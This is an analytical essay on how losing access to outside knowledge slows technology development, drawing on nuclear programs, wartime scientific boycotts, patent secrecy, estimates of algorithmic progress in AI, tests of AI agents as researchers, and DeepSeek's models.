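A more modest version of the argument holds up better. Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a program without tacit knowledge will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop. He adds that tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit. Early users of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could make it work. Later, laboratories could buy a machine to do it. An isolated developer may therefore be able to buy skill that it would have had to build up itself ten years earlier, if someone is willing to sell to it.

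### Knowing that it can be done

Followers also know that the task is possible, which the pioneer did not. When the Nth Country physicists compared themselves with Los Alamos, they listed "the advantages of knowing that a bomb could be built", along with two decades of new publications. MacKenzie accepts the point. People who have watched others ride bicycles still have to learn how to ride, but they know not to give up after the first falls.

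A rough calculation separates what a follower gains from knowing that something works and from knowing how. A government should start a project if

p · V > C,

where p is the chance that the project can succeed at all, V is the value of success and C is the cost. A rival's success pushes p close to 1 even if the rival reveals nothing about its method. Learning which method worked lowers C. If n methods look equally promising, only one works, and a team tries them one at a time, it expects to try (n + 1)/2 of them. With five methods that is three, against one for a team that already knows the answer.

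Both effects appear in the nuclear cases. The Soviet government turned a modest research effort into an all-out program after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. Many in France believed that only a superpower could build a bomb until Britain tested one in 1952, and the French government committed to building its own two years later. The United States also revealed part of its method in 1945, when it published an official history that named the two materials its project had produced. With that history and Fuchs's documents, the Soviet team was confident enough to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

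It is uncertain how many years this saved. No later country built an atomic bomb faster than the United States, even knowing that one was possible, though that knowledge probably made their programs cheaper. Three of the four countries that followed moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the United States, which had been held back by doubts about the early designs. MacKenzie offers another explanation, that tacit knowledge may matter less for this step. France still took eight years, although it knew that both weapons were possible.

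### Computers, copied and substituted

In the late 1960s the Soviet government chose to base a new family of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The country had capable designers of its own, and Sergei Lebedev, the most prominent of them, opposed the decision. The government wanted compatible machines because they could run the many programs already written for IBM's computers, so Soviet institutes wouldn't have to write their own.

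The first of these machines went into production in the early 1970s, when IBM had already moved on to its next generation, System/370. The Soviet Union and its allies went on to copy that as well. They lacked IBM's engineers and the quality of its components, but they had its published manuals and, in time, much of its software. Critics have long blamed the decision to copy IBM for keeping the Soviet industry several years behind. That is plausible, but nobody knows how the domestic designs would have fared with the same money.

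After the United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted in the 1980s, India set up a development center in 1988 and had its own machine, the PARAM 8000, by 1991. Cray's computers relied on a few very fast processors that India couldn't make. The PARAM instead linked many cheaper processors, called transputers, from a British company. India had lost access to one product but could still buy components and read the literature on parallel computing, and it remained dependent on foreign chips.

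### Discovery, rediscovery and copying

The cases differ mainly in how much of the answer the inventor already had.

| | What the inventor had | What it had to supply | Cases and time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Published science, with no proof that the goal was reachable | The idea, the method and the skill | American atomic bomb, 3 years; GCHQ's first practical method, nearly 4 |
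| Rediscovery after a known success | Proof that someone had done it, and sometimes the general approach | The details of the method, and the skill | French bomb, 5 years; Chinese bomb, about 9; Nth Country design, 3, on paper only; PARAM, about 3 |
| Copying | A description, a manual or a finished example | The skill, the parts and the industry | Soviet bomb, 4 years; British bomb, 5; Soviet version of System/360, about 8 after IBM's announcement |

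Copying wasn't reliably faster than rediscovery, largely because the copiers spent most of their time on things that no document contains.

Few AI followers make their discoveries independently, because the leading companies sell their products and everyone can see what those products do. A developer that sees only the product has to rediscover the method, as OpenAI's rivals did after the company withheld nearly all technical details of GPT-4. A developer that works from a detailed technical report is copying, as the K2 Team was when it took the layout of its largest models from DeepSeek. Most followers do some of both. Open-weight models give a follower more than any blueprint could, because it can run them as they are, much as Soviet machines ran IBM's programs.

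A secret AI project that moved past the public frontier would resemble GCHQ. Outsiders caught up with GCHQ in a few years, but they needed little more than paper and mathematical training. Outsiders trying to overtake a secret AI project would also need chips.

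## What happened when researchers lost access to published work

In a few natural experiments, some researchers lost access to published work while comparable researchers kept it. The harm from isolation is therefore easier to separate from the effects of other shortages than in the historical cases.

Papers that cite frontier research are more likely to become highly cited themselves, according to VoxEU's *The importance of frontier knowledge for the generation of ideas*. But leading scientists often cite one another, as the physicists of the quantum revolution did in the 1920s, so comparing scientists who read the best work with those who don't isn't enough to show that reading it made a difference.

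### The boycott of 1914–1926

The First World War split scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. German scientists had won more than 40 percent of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so the Allies lost contact with many of the leaders in those fields. After the fighting ended, Allied scientists boycotted Central scientists to punish them for their part in the war. The boycott weakened over time and ended in 1926.

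Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how the First World War interrupted scientific exchange, partly from the dates Harvard's librarians stamped on arriving journals. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 in the early 1920s. The delivery time for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Organizers excluded Germans from every international conference in 1919 and still from about half in 1925.

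Iaria and colleagues report that the share of references to recent work from the other camp fell by 85 percent relative to the share for work from home. Part of that figure reflects a rise in citations to home research. Their estimates imply that the other camp's share itself roughly halved, from about 26 percent of references to about 13. Scientists went on citing the enemy's prewar papers as before, so most of them probably left out the new papers because they had not seen them, not because they refused to cite enemy work.

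To find out how this affected research, the three economists compared fields that had depended on the other camp's work with fields that hadn't. They defined frontier research as the papers among the most cited 1 percent in their field, counting citations over almost a century. Before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to frontier research were to work from the Central camp, mostly from Germany, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. If access matters, the biochemists' output should have fallen more than the biologists' after 1914.

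The full comparison covers 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914 and follows each of them from 1905 to 1930. In simplified form, it estimates

Yᵢₜ = β · Rᵢ · Postₜ + αᵢ + λₜ + other controls.

Y is the output of scientist i in year t. R is the share of all prewar references in the scientist's field and country that were to frontier work from the other camp. Post is 1 after 1914 and 0 before. α captures how productive each scientist usually was, and λ captures anything that affected everyone in a given year, such as a general wartime slump. β is the extra change in output associated with dependence on the other camp.

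The table shows what the estimates imply for a field like American biochemistry compared with one like American biology. A standard deviation measures how widely output varies.

| Outcome | How Iaria and colleagues measured it | Change after 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Yearly number in 160 leading journals | 0.15 fewer a year, about a third |
| Nobel-nominated work | Whether a nominee published his most cited paper that year | Yearly chance down by 0.1 percentage points, as much as the whole prewar chance |
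| New scientific words | Words in a paper's title that no earlier title had used | 0.07 standard deviations fewer |
| Words later used in patents | How often those new words appeared in US patents 15 to 30 years later | 0.05 standard deviations fewer |

By the estimates, physicists in Italy, who depended on the other camp more than almost anyone, published 55 percent fewer papers than they would have in a field that cited only frontier work from home. The apparently dramatic Nobel result rests on only 234 nominees and on a prewar chance of about one in a thousand per year. The patent measure is the most interesting for technology. Scientists who had lost access to foreign frontier work introduced fewer words that later appeared in patents. An example of such a word is "magnetron", which a physicist introduced in a 1923 title. It later appeared in patents more than 9,500 times, and the device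 became part of radar and microwave ovens.

### The best 1 percent

Scientists who had depended on the other camp's very best papers lost the most output. For each percentage point of a scientist's references that had gone to the other camp's top 1 percent of papers, the number of papers they published each year fell by about 0.017 standard deviations. When Iaria and colleagues counted references to the top 3 percent instead, the fall was about half as large, at about 0.008.

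This ratio compares equal amounts of dependence. A scientist couldn't have lost more in total by losing only the top 1 percent of papers, since the top 3 percent includes them. The ratio is also uncertain, because it drops to about 1.5 with the strictest controls and the margins of error of the two estimates overlap. Still, the direction of the difference is consistent, which suggests that a large supply of decent papers from home could not replace a few excellent ones from abroad.

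The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half. But they had produced much more before the war, and they lost a smaller share of their prewar output than the less productive half did.

### Could the war itself explain it?

A general slump can't explain these results, but the war could if it disrupted the internationally dependent fields most. Iaria and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, comparing scientists only with others in the same field, camp and year, such as Allied chemists in 1919. The main estimate barely changed. It also held when they controlled for combat on a country's territory and for war deaths, and when they excluded chemists, who did much of the work on poison gas. The researchers also matched more than 6,500 obituaries to their list of scientists and found that those who relied on foreign work had not died at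 a higher rate.

The American results are useful because no battles took place on American soil. Before 1914, US fields that relied on research from the Central camp had been gaining on other fields. They then fell back sharply, although with only 11 fields the change is just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

Migration is a smaller worry, since only about 1 percent of scientists had switched camps between 1900 and 1914. The analysis also follows individual scientists and fixes their dependence at its prewar level. Anyone who moved to the other camp would have regained access, which should make the measured effect smaller.

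Scientists who depended on frontier work from allied countries also published less. Their output fell about half as much as that of scientists who depended on enemy work, and statistical tests don't clearly distinguish the two declines. Iaria and colleagues attribute the smaller decline to a milder interruption, since journals from allies also arrived late. But the war could also have harmed internationally minded fields in some way that had little to do with access to journals.

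The other doubt is that the estimates describe a loss of contact in general, not of published papers alone, because journals, conferences, visits and letters all suffered together. VoxEU recommends open access to journals but expects it to achieve only part of the benefit, because young researchers learn from leading scientists which papers matter. An isolated laboratory that can still download every paper has therefore kept only part of what the boycotted scientists lost.

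### American secrecy orders, 1940–1945

Wartime patent secrecy in the US offers a narrower test. An inventor normally receives a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing the invention. From July 1940, the US patent office could instead order an inventor to keep an application secret, and it suspended the patent for as long as the order lasted. Disclosure was punishable by up to two years in prison. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) puts the number of orders at about 11,200, or roughly one for every 25 applications filed during the war. They covered many fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office lifted nearly all of them on November 30, 1945, and most of those that remained concerned nuclear energy.

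Officials selected inventions that seemed important, so the secret patents can't simply be compared with the open ones. Later patents in fact cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same class and year. Gross instead used the length of secrecy. An application from 1940 could stay hidden for five years, while one from the spring of 1945 was hidden for a few months. He measured the effect of shorter secrecy as

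(secret − open, filed in 1945) − (secret − open, filed in 1940),

where each bracket is the difference in the chance that a later patent ever cited the invention, among patents of the same technical class and filing year.

He found no effect across all patents, but a clear one among inventors without government research contracts. Their secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable open patents to receive any citation, while those from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely, a difference of about 13 points. Later patents cited 86 percent of the inventions in this group at least once.

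Among government research contractors, the length of secrecy made no difference. This makes sense if secrecy does harm by keeping information from spreading, because contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted firms. The gap between the two groups is too large to be easily explained by chance, though a result that appears in only one subgroup deserves some suspicion.

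The damage was temporary. Patents filed three or four years after an invention were less likely to cite it if it had been kept secret for a long time, but the difference faded for later patents. Gross concludes that one generation of follow-on inventions was missing and that inventors did not abandon whole lines of work.

The records suggest that officials became, if anything, less selective as the war went on. They ordered secrecy for about 25 percent of the applications they reviewed in 1941 and about 40 percent in 1945. If they had become more selective, the later secret patents would have been better anyway, and his comparison would fail. Patents that officials reviewed but left open show no similar pattern over time. Companies' citations of their own patents don't either, as expected, since a company still knew about its own secret inventions.

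The records have a gap because patents did not list their references until 1947. Gross therefore also traced new words in patent titles, and found that words from inventions kept secret for a long time spread less. This check is weaker because it covers only 561 words.

The orders also kept products off the market, so outsiders could not learn about the inventions by taking them apart. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, compared with about 10 percent of new terms from other patents. After the war, companies with many secret applications in a field were less likely to patent in that field until at least 1960, and small companies reacted most. Some may have stopped inventing, while others may have kept inventing without applying for patents.

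The harm this did to the country as a whole is unknown. The technical fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, so any national slowdown may have been small.

### When access widened

If losing access slows research, gaining it should speed research up. Gross cites a study by Furman, Nagler and Watzinger of a program that supplied patent documents to libraries, and other research on publishing patents sooner. He says this work found positive effects on local patenting, citations and licensing. A study of library openings has to rule out the possibility that the libraries opened where invention was already growing. Some legal scholars doubt that inventors learn much from patents, because patent attorneys have reason to disclose as little as possible and inventors have reason not to read other people's patents.

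Two studies cited by Iaria and colleagues point the same way. Bryan and Ozcan found that inventors cited more biomedical research after the US National Institutes of Health required open access to papers it had funded. Moser and Voena found that American inventors patented more in the 1930s after the US government had licensed German patents to US companies. But the first result concerns citations rather than inventions, and the licenses in the second gave companies permission to use the German methods as well as knowledge of them.

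Access was also restored after the two wartime episodes, but with different results. New words from secret patents spread into other patents and into books as soon as the secrecy orders ended in 1945. Other information was also released after the war, but words from patents that officials had reviewed and left open did not increase in books in the same way. After the boycott, German journals reached Harvard almost as quickly in 1927 as they had before the war, yet the scientists who had relied on research from the other camp had not recovered by 1930. Four years may be too short to judge. A field may also lose the ability to use outside work after more than a decade without it, as Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity would predict.

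### From journals to AI

These studies counted papers, citations and words rather than following projects with a goal, so they can't establish whether or when an isolated AI developer would reach a given capability. Losing a third of papers would turn twelve months of work into eighteen only if progress were proportional to the number of papers. A team that published a third less might still finish on time by dropping its side projects, or it might lose an idea it needed to finish at all.

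The biochemists were also only partly isolated. They lost about a third of their frontier sources but could still read American and British work. Applying the estimates to a developer that loses all of its frontier sources would mean extrapolating linearly, well beyond the losses in most of the fields studied.

Research now travels much faster. A preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) reaches readers the day it goes online, and code and model weights can follow within minutes. Delays like those of 1917 would be hard to impose on anyone with an internet connection. They would also do more harm. The best Chinese models trail American ones by six and a half months, and a 500-day delay is about two and a half times as long. A developer that received everything that late would be reading about models its rivals had long since replaced.

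Secrecy orders kept inventions off the market as well as keeping their descriptions secret, whereas an AI company that stops publishing usually continues to sell its products. The effect of the orders may therefore overstate how much is lost by those who build on the company's work.

The result on the top 1 percent probably applies best to AI, because the findings that leading AI companies now withhold are likely to be the valuable ones. Other laboratories still publish many papers, but the boycott suggests that these would be a poor substitute for the withheld findings.

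## How much of AI progress came from shared methods

A developer that can't get other people's methods can try to make up for them with larger training runs, so researchers often measure a method by how much compute it saves. If a developer without the method needs three times as much compute to reach the same result, the method's compute-equivalent gain is 3. Estimates of these gains give a rough idea of what a developer loses when others stop sharing.

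### Compute, shared progress and "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(C) + δₜ + νⱼ + ε.

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. The left-hand side, the log-odds of the score, rises by roughly the same amount each time compute grows tenfold. The period effect δ measures how much better later models score than models with the same compute from the first period, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023. The developer effect ν, the "secret sauce" of the title, compares each company's models with small developers' models at the same compute. ε covers all other differences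 between models.

Tenfold compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds (β). Belonging to the last period, which began in July 2024, adds 0.692 (δ). Shared progress was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

M = 10^(δ/β) = 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5.

By the same conversion, DeepSeek has an advantage of 2.3 over small developers, and Microsoft and Nvidia have an advantage of about 61. Even models from a single developer could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

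Compute at the frontier grew far more than any of this. GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, used roughly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first. The table breaks down the change in log-odds between those two models, and between the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15 percent.

| Source of the change | Best model (30% to 85%) | Smallest model above 15% |
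|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer-specific efficiency | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Everything else about the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Better methods mattered more below the frontier, where the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold. If they are right, a developer with enough chips could go without several years of other people's ideas and still build models nearly as good as the best.

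But the frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose compute is an estimate from a single website. When the researchers exclude models with such estimates, the best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, and compute contributes +1.5 instead of +2.9. Even +1.5 is probably too high. Their figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 operations, matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion of its parameters, although only 37 billion are active on any one token. Counting only the active parameters gives about 10^24.5. With β unchanged, compute's contribution drops to about +0.5, less than that of shared progress. The overcount would also make DeepSeek look less efficient than it was.

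The largest developer effects come partly from distillation, because the compute figures leave out the larger models used to make the small ones. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model at the end of the table's second column, by trimming a larger model and training what remained on the larger one's outputs. For OpenAI, the conversion gives an advantage of about a factor of 10, but the margin of error is so wide that the true factor could be 1, meaning no advantage.

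### A developer frozen in early 2023

Suppose a developer had kept the average methods of early 2023 and discovered nothing itself. To match the average efficiency of late 2024 it would have needed 7.5 times the compute. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. At that rate the developer could make up the difference in

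ln(7.5)/ln(4.1) ≈ 1.4 years.

If it could only double its compute each year, perhaps because it can't import chips, it would need 2.9 years.

The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so shared progress was roughly 3.5x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other estimates, which range from 2.8x to 4x. At 3.5x a year, each further year with frozen methods would set the developer back another ten or eleven months of compute growth relative to rivals that keep improving theirs.

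The 1.4-year figure is imprecise. Mertens and colleagues also ran regressions on parts of their data, and the same conversion gives very different results for those. For the 122 models from major developers, shared progress is only 2.2x, or about seven months of compute growth. For the larger half of those models it is 51x, or 2.8 years, and for the smaller half 1.7x. Only the 51x estimate is statistically distinguishable from no progress. Oddly, in the full sample the whole gain had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024, and there was none afterward.

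The period effect can also rise for reasons other than publication. It rises whenever the average model gets more efficient, including when several companies make the same discovery and each keeps it secret, or when test questions leak into everyone's training data. Many of the 809 models are also modified versions of other models (about 770 entries are based on 211 base models), so their makers had borrowed much more than methods. A developer cut off only from publications would probably lose less than 7.5x, though one that also lost other people's data and models could lose more.

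### One large idea or many small ones

A yearly average doesn't show how much each improvement contributed to progress. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements by training small models with and without them. They started with a transformer that had 3.6 million parameters. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and nearly all current language models use it.

Researchers replaced modern components with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The factor was 1.17 for a newer activation function (the simple formula a network applies between its layers), 1.44 for a better way of encoding word order, and 1.87 for normalizing the signals at an earlier point in each layer. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying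 the separate estimates for four changes made since 2017 gives a predicted gain of 3.55, but undoing all four at once increased the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33.

So Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some methods pay off more at larger scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, at a range of sizes, and fitted

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

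to the results. L is the loss, 1.9 is the part of it that no model can remove, and α is how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. They found α = 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage therefore has no single value. It was 7.9x at a high level of loss and 29x at a lower one. From the two exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Extended to the compute of 2023, the advantage becomes 352x.

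The other large gain that Gundlach and colleagues included came from changing how developers spent compute. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into more parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and training text should grow about equally. By 2023 this rebalancing was worth 3.7x, assuming that developers had followed the earlier advice. Everything else in the analysis came to 2.6x. Multiplied together, the gains since 2012 come to about 3,360x, and the transformer and the rebalancing account for 88 percent of that on a logarithmic scale.

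The next table shows how much extra compute a developer would need to close each gap by scaling compute alone. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 10x estimate for reasoning from other researchers, and the years are calculated from the multipliers.

| What the developer lacks | Extra compute needed | Years of growth at 4.1x a year |
|---|---|---|
| All the smaller changes together | 2.6x | 0.7 |
| The rebalancing of parameters and text | 3.7x | 0.9 |
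| Average shared progress, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5x | 1.4 |
| Training models to reason before they answer | 10x | 1.6 |
| The transformer | 352x | 4.2 |

A developer that missed all the smaller changes would be about eight months behind, while one that missed only the transformer would be more than four years behind. The second developer would also fall further behind over time, because its models would improve more slowly with scale. It would need about 1.4 years to match one year of a rival's compute growth.

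The loss from isolation therefore depends on when it begins. A developer cut off in 2016 would have missed the transformer, while one cut off in 2023 would already have had both it and the rebalancing, and would mainly have risked missing the next large idea. Large ideas are also hard to keep secret for long. For example, one departing employee could pass on the advice on rebalancing in a sentence.

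The exact multipliers are very uncertain. If the gap between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger, the total of 3,360x could range from 485x to 35,860x. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 operations, so the result involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". More tuning might also have improved the LSTMs, which researchers have studied much less at scale. Still, the transformer and the rebalancing together accounted for most of the gain in every sensitivity test.

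Gundlach and colleagues point out that a developer with few chips could also come across a method as important as the transformer and discard it, because a method whose value grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment.

### What a method costs to find

The transformer took little compute to develop. Its inventors ran all the experiments in the original paper on a single machine with eight chips, and Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that these took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. He cataloged 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Developing about half of them took no more compute than training GPT-2, or used hardware no more powerful than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-center chip. He concludes that limits on compute alone, including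 American export controls, are unlikely to slow the invention of new methods much.

The experiments in Barnett's list total roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than the roughly 2.1 × 10²⁴ that the K2 Team used to pre-train its largest model. Many developers would therefore have enough compute just to repeat the successful experiments behind two leading open-weight models.

Nobody knows in advance which experiments will succeed. Barnett counts only what appeared in the papers, leaving out failed attempts, earlier research that an innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale. If nine ideas failed for each one that worked, and each failure used as much compute as a success, the total would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or seven times the K2 run. Larger tests matter too. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that, according to practitioners, many ideas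 do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Readers of a published paper avoid most of this computation.

Finding new methods also takes more compute than it used to. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that by 2028 such an innovation would typically take 10²⁴ operations and use about 1,000 H100s.

DeepSeek-V3 suggests how much a strong follower invents for itself. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett cataloged for it, DeepSeek developed five. Eleven of the 17 came from outside China, according to the countries he lists. DeepSeek's share is probably overstated, because developers are more likely to cite their own work. Four of its five innovations each took more than 8 × 10²² operations, about 80 times what GPT-2 needed. The finding that half of all innovations take little compute holds better for the older, shared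 methods than for those DeepSeek had to add.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation in total, mostly because they rearrange the same arithmetic so that many chips can share it. Testing them could still require over a thousand chips. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, the benefit of such methods counts as compute, not as shared progress, because the largest training runs would have been impossible without them. This is another reason to doubt that a developer with chips but no access to shared methods could have kept up with the frontier.

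### Data and post-training

Some of the progress these studies attribute to methods came from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Newer text was equivalent to using 12x the compute, and newer recipes to using 3.7x. Based on the paper's yearly rate, using the newest of both gave only about 15x, compared with 44x if the two gains had multiplied.

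Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text without much harm. Their tests also covered only public text, mostly selections from Common Crawl. A developer that downloaded such a filtered collection before losing access would keep the benefit of other people's filtering without knowing how they did it. With only the raw web pages, it would have to redevelop the filters.

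None of the three main studies covers post-training. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. They report that including the models makes the frontier less dependent on scale, though compute remains the largest factor. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at innovations from 2023, and Barnett considered only pre-training. Yet Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, there is too little public information about post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend. The essay's author guesses that all software improvements together, including post-training, amount to about 10x a year, with a likely range of 2x to 50x. At 10x, it would take 1.6 years of compute growth to make up for each year of frozen methods, about twice as much as the pre-training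 estimates imply.

Research from 2026 suggests that a follower needs a strong base model as well as the recipe for reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that this training mostly selects among ways of reasoning already present in the pre-training text, and it found no new ones emerging. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied the compute for both stages and derived a scaling law for how pre-training affects the results of reinforcement learning. Millidge (2025) had similarly argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work partly because models had become good enough to earn some reward by their own attempts. A developer with a strong base model might therefore gain more from a simple published recipe than a developer with a weak one would from a rival's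 complete instructions.

### AI agents as substitute researchers

A developer with enough compute and data still needs people who know what to try. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier development, and an isolated developer may have access to few of them. It could try to use AI agents instead.

Agents do well when a program can score the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier experiments in which agents beat human baselines at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weaker models to train a stronger one. It also lists CORE-Bench, which measures whether agents can reproduce published studies from the original code and data. That ability is useful to a developer that still receives papers and wants to adopt them quickly. The benchmark provides little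 evidence about how agents would perform for a developer cut off from papers, because the code and data would be missing too.

Tests of new research by AI have mostly relied on peer review. AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. But reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

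Kirgis and colleagues designed a stricter test, using the research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model is given unfamiliar kinds of tabular data. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and access to the open web. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would for a conference. The agents' position was close to that of a developer that knows which problem a rival has worked on but not what the rival found.

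Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers. But they abandoned good ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented the negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human experts later criticized, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

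Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain them. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, and their result may not hold for long.

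For now, agents could relieve a shortage of engineers more than a shortage of experienced researchers. They should be most useful where a developer can measure success cheaply. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt with observing that improving training text is this kind of work, since an automated researcher can train on each version and compare the results. Deciding which unproven idea deserves a large, expensive test is harder to hand over to agents, and that decision determines whether a developer finds the next transformer. A developer cut off from other companies' models would also have to rely on its own agents, which may be weaker than the ones that failed here.

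## Developers who worked with restricted inputs

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, is the best-known developer to have built strong models under restrictions. American rules limit which chips it can buy, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China. But DeepSeek can still use published papers, open-weight models and the public web.

### DeepSeek from V3 to V4

DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had made this chip for China by slowing down the links between chips on its H100. The famous cost of V3 is a multiplication:

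2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour ≈ $5.6 million.

The $2 is an assumed rental price. The sum leaves out salaries, the price of buying the chips and, as DeepSeek pointed out, earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek says R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, cost another $294,000, but that figure doesn't include the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on.

The company released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report. Six operations per active parameter per token gives

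6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations,

about three times as many as V3 needed. At V3's efficiency and rental price, pre-training V4-Pro would have cost roughly $16 million. The smaller V4-Flash took only about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, fewer than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base model (the model before post-training) still beat that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks.

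Much of the design reduces the hardware needed. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro uses 27 percent as much arithmetic per new token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much memory to store the context. DeepSeek also wrote software that lets chips exchange data while they calculate, so slower links between them cause less delay.

V4 uses many methods from outside the company, and at least one of them didn't work until DeepSeek changed it. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal. Hyper-Connections, a method from researchers at ByteDance, widen that signal into several parallel streams and let every layer mix them:

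Xₗ₊₁ = BₗXₗ + CₗFₗ(AₗXₗ).

X holds the streams, F is the layer itself, and A, B and C are learned mixing weights. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. For example, if B stretched the signal by 10 percent at each of V4-Pro's 61 layers, the signal would end up more than 300 times as large. DeepSeek therefore forced B to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to 1, because such a matrix can't stretch the signal. This is an example of absorptive capacity, since anyone could read the paper on Hyper-Connections, but a developer needed experience with large runs to make the method work in one.

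Like the K2 Team, DeepSeek had sudden jumps in the loss. Going back to an older copy of the model helped only for a while, so DeepSeek settled on two other remedies. It used slightly older weights to choose which parts of the model handle a token, and it capped extreme values inside the network, a method OpenAI had described in 2025. DeepSeek published both remedies, though it says it doesn't fully understand why they work.

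*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro is about three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests. The estimate is the developer's own, and reasoning tests cover the kind of task with the clearest right answers.

### Which chips trained V4

Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. In February 2026 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation of chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to ship to China. The official said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia (The Business Times, *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia’s best chip despite US ban*). DeepSeek had earlier denied using Blackwell and named the H800 and Huawei's Ascend 910C instead, according to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025).

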